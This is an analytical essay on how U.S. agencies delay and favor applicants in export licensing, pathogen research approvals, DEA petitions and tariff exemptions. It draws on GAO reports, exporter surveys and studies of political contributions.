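Officials could object that no two applicants are alike. Two buyers of the same chip have different owners, customers and histories, and two laboratories with the same pathogen have different buildings and staff. An official who approves one application and refuses another can nearly always point to some difference, and sometimes that difference is important but not visible to outsiders.

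This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between individual companies, especially when the files are secret. It is a much weaker reason to distrust re-review. The ten disability agencies had the same file for each claim, so differences between applicants can't explain their disagreements.

The objection is also stronger for some decisions than for others. In 1999, GAO examined the licenses for 43 campaigns to launch American-made commercial satellites on Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian rockets. The launches differed in many ways, but U.S. policy for all of them was to avoid revealing technology that could improve foreign rockets or missiles. The licenses for 35 campaigns included the same five safeguards. The Commerce Department left three of these out of the licenses it issued for the other eight between 1994 and 1997: monitors from the Defense Department, a plan for controlling technology,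 and strict compliance with the safeguards agreement between the two governments.

GAO attributed the omissions for those eight launches to Commerce's policy at the time, under which it didn't consider the three conditions necessary. From 1997 on, every licensed campaign had all five. The differences therefore depended on when a company applied and which department handled the license, rather than on how safe the launch was. Neither Defense nor State had objected to the omissions, so review by several departments didn't prevent them. Defense sent monitors to three of the eight launches anyway, so supervision differed less than the license conditions suggest.

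GAO already has access to export license files, so it could properly test whether licensing officers decide consistently. It could take 200 closed applications, remove the decisions and recommendations, and give each file to several officers with only the information available at the time. The sample would need plenty of refused and disputed cases, because a sample of routine sales would make almost any agency look consistent. If two officers each approve 96 percent of applications, they will agree about 92 percent of the time by chance. The officers should also record their reasons and any conditions they would attach to a license.

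## Delay and its cost to legitimate applicants

A blind re-review of closed files would miss the applicants who never got a decision. Officials refuse an application by delay, whether or not they intend to, when they could decide it but leave it open until the permission is no longer worth having. By then the customer has bought from someone else, the grant has run out, or the applicant has given up.

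A license application may be delayed because officials are still checking something that could change their decision, such as who really owns a data center in Malaysia. It may also be waiting for an understaffed office to start reviewing it, or for a political appointee to act on a finished review. In each case the applicant hears nothing and may lose the sale. Hiring more licensing officers would shorten the wait for a review to start, but it wouldn't speed up the appointee's decision.

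The causes of delay can overlap. A government that understaffs an office for years has, in a sense, chosen delay, though every applicant then has to wait, including those it favors.

### How a 97 percent approval rate can mislead

Suppose 100 people apply for permission. A year later the agency has approved 60 and denied 2, and the other 38 are still waiting or have withdrawn. The agency can truthfully report that it approved 97 percent of the applications it decided (60 of 62), even though only 60 percent of the applicants have permission.

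Average processing times can mislead in the same way if they cover only decided cases. Suppose the 62 decisions took 40 days on average and the other 38 applicants are all still waiting after 300 days. The agency's published average is 40 days. If it then decided all 38 cases at once, the average would rise to about 139 days, and the agency would look slower because it had cleared its backlog.

Export licensing has produced similar percentages. BIS denied only 2 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*. It approved 85 percent, or about 98 percent of those it either approved or denied. Many of the other 13 percent may only have needed correcting, so the figures don't prove that BIS blocked many people. But we can learn little from a low denial rate alone, because it doesn't show how many applications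 were neither approved nor denied.

### The export backlog

In early February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, BIS told its licensing officers to "hold without action" all applications filed after February 5. The law firm Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* reports that the bureau gave no explanation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quotes an industry official with more than two decades of experience who had "never seen them stop like this." The pause was still in effect in March, according to Transport Topics.

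Neither careful review nor understaffing explains an order to stop work on every new application. A new administration may want to settle its policy before it issues licenses, and buyers could stock up if BIS kept approving sales it was about to restrict. Those are reasons to hold some applications, but not to hold all of them, as BIS did.

The backlog continued after the pause ended. Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) reported that, according to two sources in August 2025, thousands of applications were stalled. By then BIS was also losing staff. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in its licensing branch had left by spring 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article in Transport Topics.

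Several of these people also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, so spending even five minutes on each would take him over eight hours a day. He has software to speed up the checks. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

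The official figures look much better. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Its average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, under President Biden, and 62 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came before the change of government, so the average doesn't show that licensing slowed under Trump.

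The average processing time of about 60 days covers only the applications BIS processed, so it doesn't show that licensing kept its pace. If officers finished the easy files and left the contentious ones, the average could stay the same while the backlog grew.

The number of licenses BIS processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025, according to two of Bloomberg's sources. The person familiar with the bureau's operations blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Both plausibly explain much of the decline, but some companies may have applied less often because they no longer expected an answer in time.

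The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also defends its record by saying it ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. Even allowing for the different periods, that is a large change in policy. But BIS could carry out a strict policy by denying applications instead of delaying them, which would give exporters reasons and a chance to appeal.

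Checks on foreign buyers don't seem to explain much of the wait either. BIS completed only 54 checks before shipment in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 applications it processed that calendar year. This suggests that few exporters were waiting for an American official to visit their customer. Officials can also investigate buyers in other ways, such as through intelligence reports, so they may still have reviewed applications carefully.

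### What exporters report

In one of two small surveys of exporters in 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, received 31 substantive answers between January and March, mostly from large semiconductor companies. In its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit.

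Some answers suggest that BIS was understaffed. Companies complained that it took a long time to assign a licensing officer and lacked people who understood semiconductors. Other answers suggest that BIS was refusing applications by delaying them. Several companies said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, had reached the last stage and were waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. Companies for which China was a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. The gap may not reflect deliberate delay, since only seven companies were in the second group and sales to China may be harder to judge.

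The US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies that do business with China, ran the other survey in July. It also had 31 respondents, but only 20 or 21 answered some of the questions, so a single company changes those results by about five percentage points. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

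The respondents in both surveys would benefit from faster approvals, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The same company could have answered both. We therefore can't use the surveys to estimate how long a typical exporter waits. They are better evidence that some large companies wait far longer than the official average. That is compatible with BIS's figures because most applications aren't for semiconductors.

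More than half the companies in the CSIS survey had lost business because of delays. Some no longer pursued certain sales, and those sales won't appear in any count of denied or pending applications. In the trade group's survey, 82 percent of companies said their pending licenses covered products for which foreign suppliers had comparable alternatives. If they are right, a delay can make the American company lose the sale without keeping the technology from the buyer. But exporters have an incentive to call a competitor's product comparable, so BIS would need to check.

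Even sales to allies can take months. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to send chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Transport Topics. The person familiar with BIS replied that such sales need a license only if the chip could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. The applications may therefore have been less routine than one would expect for sales to allies.

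### Waiting to work with pathogens

Of the 15 laboratories seeking to join the select agent program in 2024, 12 had applied in earlier years, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Seven of the 15 succeeded, and since only three were new applicants, at least four of those seven had applied before 2024.

An application may be old because the laboratory is still installing locks or fixing problems, rather than because officials neglected it. The published totals don't separate these applicants from those who are ready and waiting for an inspector. A better measure would be how many days each application spent with the government and how many with the laboratory.

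Individual scientists also wait for clearance. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public health laboratories. They found that FBI clearance could take one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for foreigners, whose records are harder to obtain. Until they are cleared, new employees need a constant escort near the pathogens and can do little or none of the work.

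Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay people through the wait. A foreign microbiologist with a clean record can therefore miss out on a job without any official refusing her, and the program's count of refusals won't include her. The interviews can't show how common this is, because Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and didn't try to measure the costs. The institutions they consulted could still hire skilled staff.

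In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, described a similar change. In 1998 she waited about a month for access to a laboratory with the highest level of containment. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory for training. Part of that wait came from medical and psychological tests, and the Army had its own rules on top of the federal ones.

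### Fewer papers per million dollars

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure how the 2001 and 2002 laws affected research. It counts papers, authors and collaborations in anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws. For comparison, it uses research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent.

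After 2002, scientists in the field published more papers each year, more new authors joined, and more organizations worked together. The work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, although the researchers had expected it to. But authors also joined and left the field at a higher rate, which didn't happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* found that anthrax research produced 17 papers per million dollars of US funding before the laws and 3 afterward, while Ebola research went from 14 to 6. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000 for anthrax and from about $71,000 to $167,000 for Ebola.

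The laws probably caused some of the increase. Researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, that they were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls, and some said the paperwork made their work take twice as long. But the government also increased funding sharply in the same years. If a budget grows fivefold and laboratories can only double their output, each paper costs two and a half times as much even without new rules. Some of the new money may have paid for buildings or vaccine development, which produce few papers at first.

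Berger and colleagues similarly criticize most earlier studies of the select agent rules for not separating the effects of the rules from changes in funding and publishing. The study by Dias and colleagues also measured the cost of the laws as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that cost came from waiting for permission. It is good evidence that research became more expensive per paper, but much weaker evidence that slow approvals were the reason.

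American scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but only in research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. The cause is hard to identify, because the laws mainly restricted possession of the dangerous strains, and one might have expected the decline in research that used them.

### Petitions without an answer

Some requests to the DEA outside medical research have also gone unanswered. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, people can ask the agency for an exemption to use a controlled drug in religious ceremonies. GAO found in a 2024 review that 24 petitioners did so from fiscal 2016 to January 2024, and that the DEA granted none of their requests.

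The DEA hadn't decided any of the six petitions concerning psilocybin. Three petitioners had withdrawn, and the other three had been waiting for between eight months and more than three years. Petitions for other drugs had been pending even longer, in one case for almost eight years.

These decisions are difficult because the DEA has to judge whether a belief is sincere, and a group could use religion as a cover for selling drugs. But the DEA's guidance didn't give petitioners a timeframe for a decision. GAO recommended that the agency set one, explain its standards and the information it needs, and give petitioners a way to get updates on their cases.

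The DEA accepted all four recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open. The DEA had started drafting a rule on the petitions in 2019, and it sent a draft to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy in January 2026. The office returned the draft with comments a month later. Researchers have a stronger legal position than these petitioners, but they can also wait a long time, as Lyle Craker did when he spent 12 years seeking permission to grow marijuana.

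### Is waiting the price of security?

Officials can reasonably argue that a mistaken approval is worse than a late one. BIS can license a delayed chip sale next month, but it can't easily retrieve chips from a Chinese weapons laboratory. Even people frustrated by the delays may accept this. Hensley called the pathogen rules "the price of doing business," and CSIS describes rigorous review of sensitive exports as necessary for national security.

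The argument works only if the wait makes a mistake less likely. A two-month wait may do that if officials spend it tracing a buyer's owners, but not if the application sits unopened. Some delays reduce security. If a vaccine project stalls because its microbiologist is waiting for clearance, the country is less prepared for the disease the rules were supposed to guard against. Congress recognized this when it first ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996. *Pathogen Security* explains that Congress required the regulations to keep the pathogens available for legitimate research and education.

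### Approval by default

A deadline has little force if nothing happens when the agency misses it. Under approval by default, an applicant who hasn't received an answer by the deadline may go ahead. The agency then has to justify stopping the applicant, since silence no longer does so. The HALT Fentanyl Act gives a version of this right to researchers who already have a registration.

Whether it is wise to approve all overdue applications depends on how much damage a bad approval could do. Suppose 1 percent of them would put a technology in the wrong hands. Approving them all would help 99 legitimate applicants for every dangerous one. This would do more good than harm if the harm from one bad approval were less than 99 times the benefit of one good approval. That may be true of spare parts for oil drilling equipment, but it is unlikely to be true of anthrax.

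Dangerous applications would probably make up a larger share of overdue files than of all files, because officials spend longer on suspicious ones. A smuggler might also apply at a busy time, hoping that nobody would get to his file.

Officials might also deny an application on the last day, or return it as incomplete, to keep it from being approved by default. GAO found that export reviewers whose silence counts as consent have sometimes recommended denial just to get more information. An overworked office might start with the applications closest to their deadlines when it should start with the most dangerous.

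Approval by default therefore makes most sense for people the government has already vetted and for small changes to work it has already approved. It makes much less sense for a first-time buyer of advanced chips or a new laboratory that wants to handle Ebola virus.

In 2003, the government reached a compromise over clearances for pathogen research. Laboratories and their staff needed clearance by November 12, but according to Perkel's *'Select agent' clearances delayed*, officials had completed only about half of the inspections as the deadline approached. The American Society for Microbiology asked for a postponement because scientists would otherwise have had to stop work through no fault of their own.

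The agencies offered provisional approval to applicants who had submitted all their information by the deadline. The Agriculture Department's provisional approval lasted until officials granted or denied access, according to CIDRAP's *USDA will issue temporary permits to handle 'select agents'*. A dangerous person could have kept working during the check, but many of the applicants already had the pathogens lawfully, so the risk was smaller than it would have been with newcomers.

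The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced in April, is more cautious. Under the bill, BIS "should" decide an export application within 90 days. If it hadn't decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why and ask for any information it still needed. The exporter still couldn't ship, but it would know whether to send more information or look for another customer.

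The bill would also make BIS report every quarter how many applications were on hold, how many had been pending for at least 90 days, and why. Those figures would include the undecided applications that a 97 percent approval rate leaves out. But BIS would only have to send them to two congressional committees, so a waiting exporter might never see them.

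## Favoritism and political influence

When thousands of applications are waiting, officials have to choose which to read first. They may read an application from a company with friends in the government earlier or more generously than an equally good one from a company without them. An official shows favoritism when the decision on an application depends on the official's relationship with the applicant rather than on its risk or merit.

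Officials are supposed to consider facts about an applicant that affect the risk or merit of the application. BIS should be warier of a buyer that has illegally resold chips before, and the FDA should ask whether a psychiatrist knows how to run a trial. A donation to the president's party affects neither risk nor merit. Officials can also treat a political opponent worse than other applicants, as some people claim they did to Anthropic in 2026.

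### Bribery, industrial policy and lobbying

Favoritism, unlike bribery, doesn't require an official to agree to act in return for something valuable. A licensing officer may help a donor out of gratitude, or to please a superior, without anyone having asked. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1991 that an official who accepts a campaign contribution commits extortion only by taking it in return for an explicit promise. Most favoritism is therefore not a crime, and a lack of prosecutions doesn't show that it is rare.

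Industrial policy, like favoritism, helps some companies more than others, but an open policy uses an announced criterion that any company can try to meet. A government could, for example, presume approval for chips going to data centers run by American companies. Competitors might dislike the policy, but they would know what it was. It would become favoritism if officials quietly relaxed the criterion for one company.

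Lobbying is harder to classify because it can supply true and useful information. A lobbyist might tell BIS that a Korean company already sells the same machine to the same buyer, so refusing the license would achieve nothing. If BIS would have given that fact the same weight coming from a stranger, the lobbyist has informed the decision without distorting it. But the stranger may never get a meeting, so even honest lobbying can favor companies that can afford it.

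### What a fair test needs

A higher approval rate for donors doesn't by itself show favoritism, because donors may apply for lower-risk sales. Suppose BIS approves 95 percent of low-risk sales and 50 percent of high-risk sales, whoever applies. If 90 of 100 applications from donors are low-risk, but only 50 of 100 from everyone else, BIS will approve 90.5 percent of the donors' applications and 72.5 percent of the others. The donors' approval rate would be 18 points higher even though BIS treated everyone alike.

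To detect favoritism in export licensing, a researcher would need to know who applied, how risky each application was, and what the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided. Campaign contributions and lobbying expenses are public, but license files are confidential, so outsiders can't compare a politically connected company with a similar one that BIS refused.

The chip records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 reveal little about favoritism. The four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies account for about 31 percent of the approved chips, based on figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But the records can't show whether the sellers got special treatment, because the only sellers in them are Nvidia and AMD, both large companies with access to senior officials,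 and there is no unconnected seller to compare them with.

### Relief from the China tariffs

The closest thing to a proper test of political influence comes from a tariff exemption program that published its decisions. In July 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and it let importers request exemptions for particular products. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president, alone decided these requests. It was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China.

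*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 exemption requests by publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. The USTR granted 1,022 of them, or 14.6 percent. The paper compares these decisions with each company's lobbying and with contributions by its political action committee, a fund that gives candidates money collected from employees and others connected to the company.

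The researchers used spending from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the first tariffs, so the companies could hardly have donated to get relief from them. They also divided each company's spending by its assets so that large companies wouldn't look more political merely because of their size.

The table shows their estimates. A standard deviation is a measure of how much companies typically differ from the average.

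| Difference between requests | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Contributions to Republicans higher by one standard deviation | +3.9 |
| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | +2.2 |
| Contributions to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | −3.4 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product instead of a part or material | −1.7 (not statistically significant) |
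| Product in an industry that China's government had made a priority | −67.3 |

The last estimate, a gap of 67 points, is too large to take literally. Products in China's priority industries made up 39 percent of the sample and almost never got relief, so the USTR must have approved about 24 percent of the other requests. The real gap was therefore closer to 24 points. Even so, the program's stated criteria mattered, and strategic importance to China mattered more than any political connection.

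Only about one request in seven succeeds, but the political effects are still substantial. Fotak and colleagues estimate that lobbying and contributions together produced 94 more approvals than the companies would otherwise have received, an increase of about 10 percent. Politics changed more than 94 decisions, because this is a net figure and some companies gained approvals by contributing to Republicans while others lost them by contributing to Democrats.

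### Could something else explain the pattern?

Republican donors might have deserved relief more often for reasons unrelated to their donations. For example, China aimed its retaliatory tariffs at Republican areas, and the administration may have wanted to protect companies there. *Section 301 and politics* (Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, 2024) found that approval was 10 percent more likely in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. Helping a loyal county is also favoritism, but it could make a company's donations look more important than they were.

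Fotak and colleagues tested this by leaving out states that had consistently elected Republican senators. They also accounted for each company's industry, state, number of employees and exposure to political risk. The effects of the contributions held in all these checks, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in several of them. The evidence is therefore stronger for contributions than for lobbying.

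Most of the other results are consistent with this. Contributions to senators had larger effects than contributions to politicians in general, and companies did better if they had hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration before or afterward. But donors to President Trump's inauguration did no better than others. That is surprising if officials were rewarding gifts, because an inauguration donation is an unusually direct way to please a president.

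The sums also make it unlikely that companies were simply buying approvals. The average company had given Republicans about $2 for every $1 million of its assets, or roughly $15,000 for a company with $7.3 billion in assets. An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, so a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance of approval was worth about $2 million per request. The contributions may mainly be a sign of long-standing ties to one party. If officials decided differently because of those ties, that was still favoritism, even if the money made no difference.

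When the USTR approved a request that the researchers' statistical model had rated unlikely to succeed, the company's shares rose about 2 percent more than expected over five days. Share prices barely moved when the model had rated approval likely, apparently because investors had already factored it into the price.

### The steel and aluminum comparison

Importers could also ask the Commerce Department for relief from separate tariffs on steel and aluminum. The public could object to individual requests, and the department's Inspector General oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues expected this scrutiny to leave less room for favoritism. They examined 14,671 requests and found no relationship between approval and either contributions or lobbying.

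This comparison is useful because the same administration ran both programs. The sample was also twice as large, so an effect of three or four points would probably have shown up. But we can't be sure that oversight made the difference. Commerce approved nearly 89 percent of these requests, so most companies didn't need a favor to get approved. The two programs also covered different products and had different staff.

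The steel and aluminum program also drew suspicion. In October 2019 the Inspector General warned that undocumented contacts between Commerce officials and companies opposing requests gave the appearance of improper influence. A study of the applicants' donations wouldn't detect influence by their opponents. The warning does support the case for oversight, though, because the Inspector General was in a position to notice the problem and report it.

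### Did lobbying help officials decide?

Yan (2025) argues in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* that lobbying improved decisions on the China tariffs. The USTR received about 53,000 exclusion requests and had few people to read them, so it relied heavily on what companies told it. Yan found that requests from companies that lobbied on these tariffs were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than comparable requests from others.

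Yan's explanation is a model in which each company knows how much harm the tariff on its product does, but the government doesn't. Lobbying costs money, so it is worthwhile only for companies that expect a large benefit from relief and have a good chance of getting it. The government can therefore learn something from a company's decision to lobby, and it gets an imperfect indication of the harm from what the lobbyist says. It approves the request if the expected benefit is large enough, judged by its own political priorities.

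Yan fits the model to the data and compares the result with a hypothetical world without lobbying. Lobbying raises the approval rate from 4.8 to 7.9 percent and directs relief to products where it does more good. Lobbying also lowers the average tariff from 24.3 to 20.7 percent, because the government expects higher tariffs to make more companies spend money on lobbying. Overall, the economic loss from the tariffs falls by about 18 percent.

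These results depend on an assumption the paper doesn't test, that lobbying can inform officials but can't change their political priorities. Officials in the model therefore never grant a request as a favor to a lobbyist, and the 18 percent estimates how much lobbying helped if it worked by supplying information. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 got no relief. That is evidence against the idea that any company could buy an approval, but officials could still have favored particular companies.

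Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025) found in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* that lobbying helped large companies much more than small ones and did little or nothing for the smallest. They doubt that companies were mainly trading favors with the administration, because most lobbying on these tariffs targeted Congress. They also doubt that lobbyists told the USTR much it didn't know, because the requests already contained the relevant facts. Their preferred explanation is that companies lobbied to show how badly they needed relief, and that officials gave priority to large employers.

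Officials can defend that priority as a way to protect jobs. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when companies have very different budgets. A large manufacturer can easily afford a $50,000 lobbying campaign, while a family business might not be able to, even if the tariff was about to bankrupt it.

If contributions merely helped companies get information to officials, it is also hard to see why giving to Democrats would reduce the companies' chances. Neither Yan's paper nor the study of large firms refutes this partisan pattern. Lobbying may well have informed officials who also favored their party's supporters.

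### Why tariffs are an imperfect stand-in

Export licensing might be more vulnerable to favoritism than tariff relief was. When the USTR granted a request, every company importing the same product got the same relief, so a favor to a donor also helped the donor's competitors. An export license helps only the company that holds it. Journalists and rivals could also read the tariff decisions, but they can't read export licensing decisions.

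Other differences make favoritism less likely. Up to four departments review an export application, so a Commerce official who wants to help a friend may have to persuade Defense, Energy and State. Officials may also be more reluctant to grant an unjustified license, which could give a foreign army better weapons, than an unjustified tariff exemption, which costs the government some revenue. And BIS approves most applications, so fewer companies need special help.

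We therefore can't apply the 3.9-point effect to export licenses, or even say whether the effect there would be larger or smaller. Fotak and colleagues studied a single administration and could observe only some connections. Their study does show that political ties can affect thousands of decisions that each look plausible, and that this influence can be shown without proving a bribe.

### Loral's satellite

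In February 1998 President Clinton allowed Loral Space & Communications to export the Chinasat 8 communications satellite for launch on a Chinese rocket. Sanctions imposed after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square prohibited such exports unless the president found that a waiver was in the national interest.

Loral's chief executive, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. The Justice Department was investigating whether Loral had illegally helped China improve its rockets after one crashed in 1996 carrying a Loral satellite. Justice officials warned the White House that a waiver could make it harder to win a case against the company. Clinton knew of their concern when he signed the waiver.

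The donations and the waiver are well documented, and critics inferred that the donations had influenced the waiver. Clinton and Schwartz denied this. The State Department had recommended the waiver, and President George H. W. Bush had granted similar ones. Charles La Bella, who led the Justice Department's investigation of campaign fundraising, wrote in an internal memo that he had no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced the president. He wrote this even though he wanted an independent prosecutor to investigate the White House's fundraising.

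His conclusion is good evidence against bribery but weaker evidence against favoritism. The earlier waivers show that Loral didn't need special treatment to launch a satellite in China, but not that a company under criminal investigation would have received a waiver without a major donor in charge. To know that, we would need a comparable case.

In 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement without admitting or denying the accusations, and the Justice Department brought no criminal charges. Chinasat 8 never flew on a Chinese rocket. Congress had meanwhile transferred satellite licensing from Commerce to State, but the president could still grant waivers.

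### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China, in connection with export licenses for those chips. President Trump said publicly that he had first asked for 20 percent. When the government later agreed to allow sales of a better Nvidia chip, the H200, it asked for a larger share. ArcaMax reported that the president posted, "$25% will be paid to the United States of America."

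The H200 sales came with other limits. China could import at most half as many of the chips as companies sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the testing brought the chips into the country, the government could collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

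That arrangement may be legally safer than the first one. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for license applications. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15 percent payment, and that a request for it could expose the company to lawsuits.

The payments go to the government rather than to an official, so they are not bribes. They are closer to rationing by price, except that the government didn't invite every exporter to bid. Two companies negotiated terms with the president while thousands of others waited for BIS to read their applications.

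It is less clear whether the payments, or Nvidia's access to the president, changed the decisions. Nvidia had already received the assurance Becher describes, that it could resume its H20 sales, when the companies and the president announced the 15 percent deal. The money may therefore have been an additional demand rather than the reason for the new policy. But Nvidia was still waiting for its licenses when it agreed to pay, which gave the government a strong bargaining position.

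The events of April 2025 show why timing is unreliable evidence of influence. NPR reported that month that the administration had dropped plans to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's club. Within days, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction after all. Someone who knew only about the dinner and NPR's report would have had a persuasive but wrong account of what Huang had obtained.

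The administration argues that selling China somewhat older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a real argument for an open policy, and AMD got the same terms as Nvidia in 2025. But a share of the revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, and an official reviewing the next application would know how much money a refusal could cost. If the nearly 880,000 approved chips sold for $25,000 each, a 25 percent share would be about $5.5 billion. The government hasn't necessarily received anything like that much, because the records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

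Many of the president's allies in Congress disliked the policy. In January 2026 the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licenses for certain chip exports, as Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that said the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States favorably against China. The dispute was about who should have discretion over the sales, and the vote isn't evidence that the president had misused it.

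In November 2026 senior Democrats on two congressional committees began investigating the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Huang had just resigned as chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, and President Trump claimed credit, NPR reported. In December a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek.

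### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

During a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump announced plans for a very large AI campus that the Emirati company G42 would build there. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of its president.

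Tahnoon also had business with the Trump family. An investment company he chairs, MGX, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East. World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back its currency. At 4 percent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year.

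In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump said he had not known about the purchase and that his sons handled the business. The White House and World Liberty denied that the purchase had any connection with the chips. The New York Times, which had investigated the chip and currency deals in 2025, said it had no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

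The United States also had ordinary reasons to approve the chips. The Biden administration had already licensed some for Microsoft's data centers in the Emirates, and American officials wanted the country to build its AI industry with American technology instead of Chinese. On the day Commerce authorized G42's purchase, it also let the Saudi company Humain buy the same amount, which suggests a regional policy rather than a special favor to Tahnoon. But the Trump family business also has projects in Saudi Arabia, so Humain isn't a good example of an applicant without such ties.

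The conflict of interest is easier to establish than the favoritism. A BIS licensing officer with a financial stake in an applicant's business partner would generally have to stay out of the decision, but the federal criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president. Even if the chip approvals were sound, a competitor whose application BIS refused would have reason to wonder whether investing in World Liberty might have changed the decision.

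### Laboratories that the government owns

An agency can also favor itself. The CDC and the Agriculture Department run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates some of their own laboratories. The government also had a stake in its own decisions when the only legal source of marijuana for research was a farm under federal contract.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined incidents in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely before using it or sending it elsewhere as harmless. The program had counted 10 from 2003 through 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The program had referred incidents at various laboratories for further investigation, but not two in 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department.

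This looks like favoritism, though the two incidents might have been less serious than those the program referred. GAO found that the program had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, which made it hard for officials or their critics to show whether the department's laboratories had been treated fairly.

A year later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticized the program's structure. Experts told the auditors that the CDC and the Agriculture Department's inspection service couldn't be fully independent when they oversaw their own laboratories. The two agencies had tried to reduce the problem by inspecting each other's laboratories. They agreed in 2012 that the Agriculture Department would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories the Agriculture Department owned.

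The Agriculture Department's inspectors then led at least three inspections of laboratories that their own department owned or operated, including one that belonged to the inspection service itself. Officials told GAO they had overlooked the change to the agreement. That may well be true, but a safeguard against conflicts of interest offers little protection if the people it restrains can forget about it and nobody notices.

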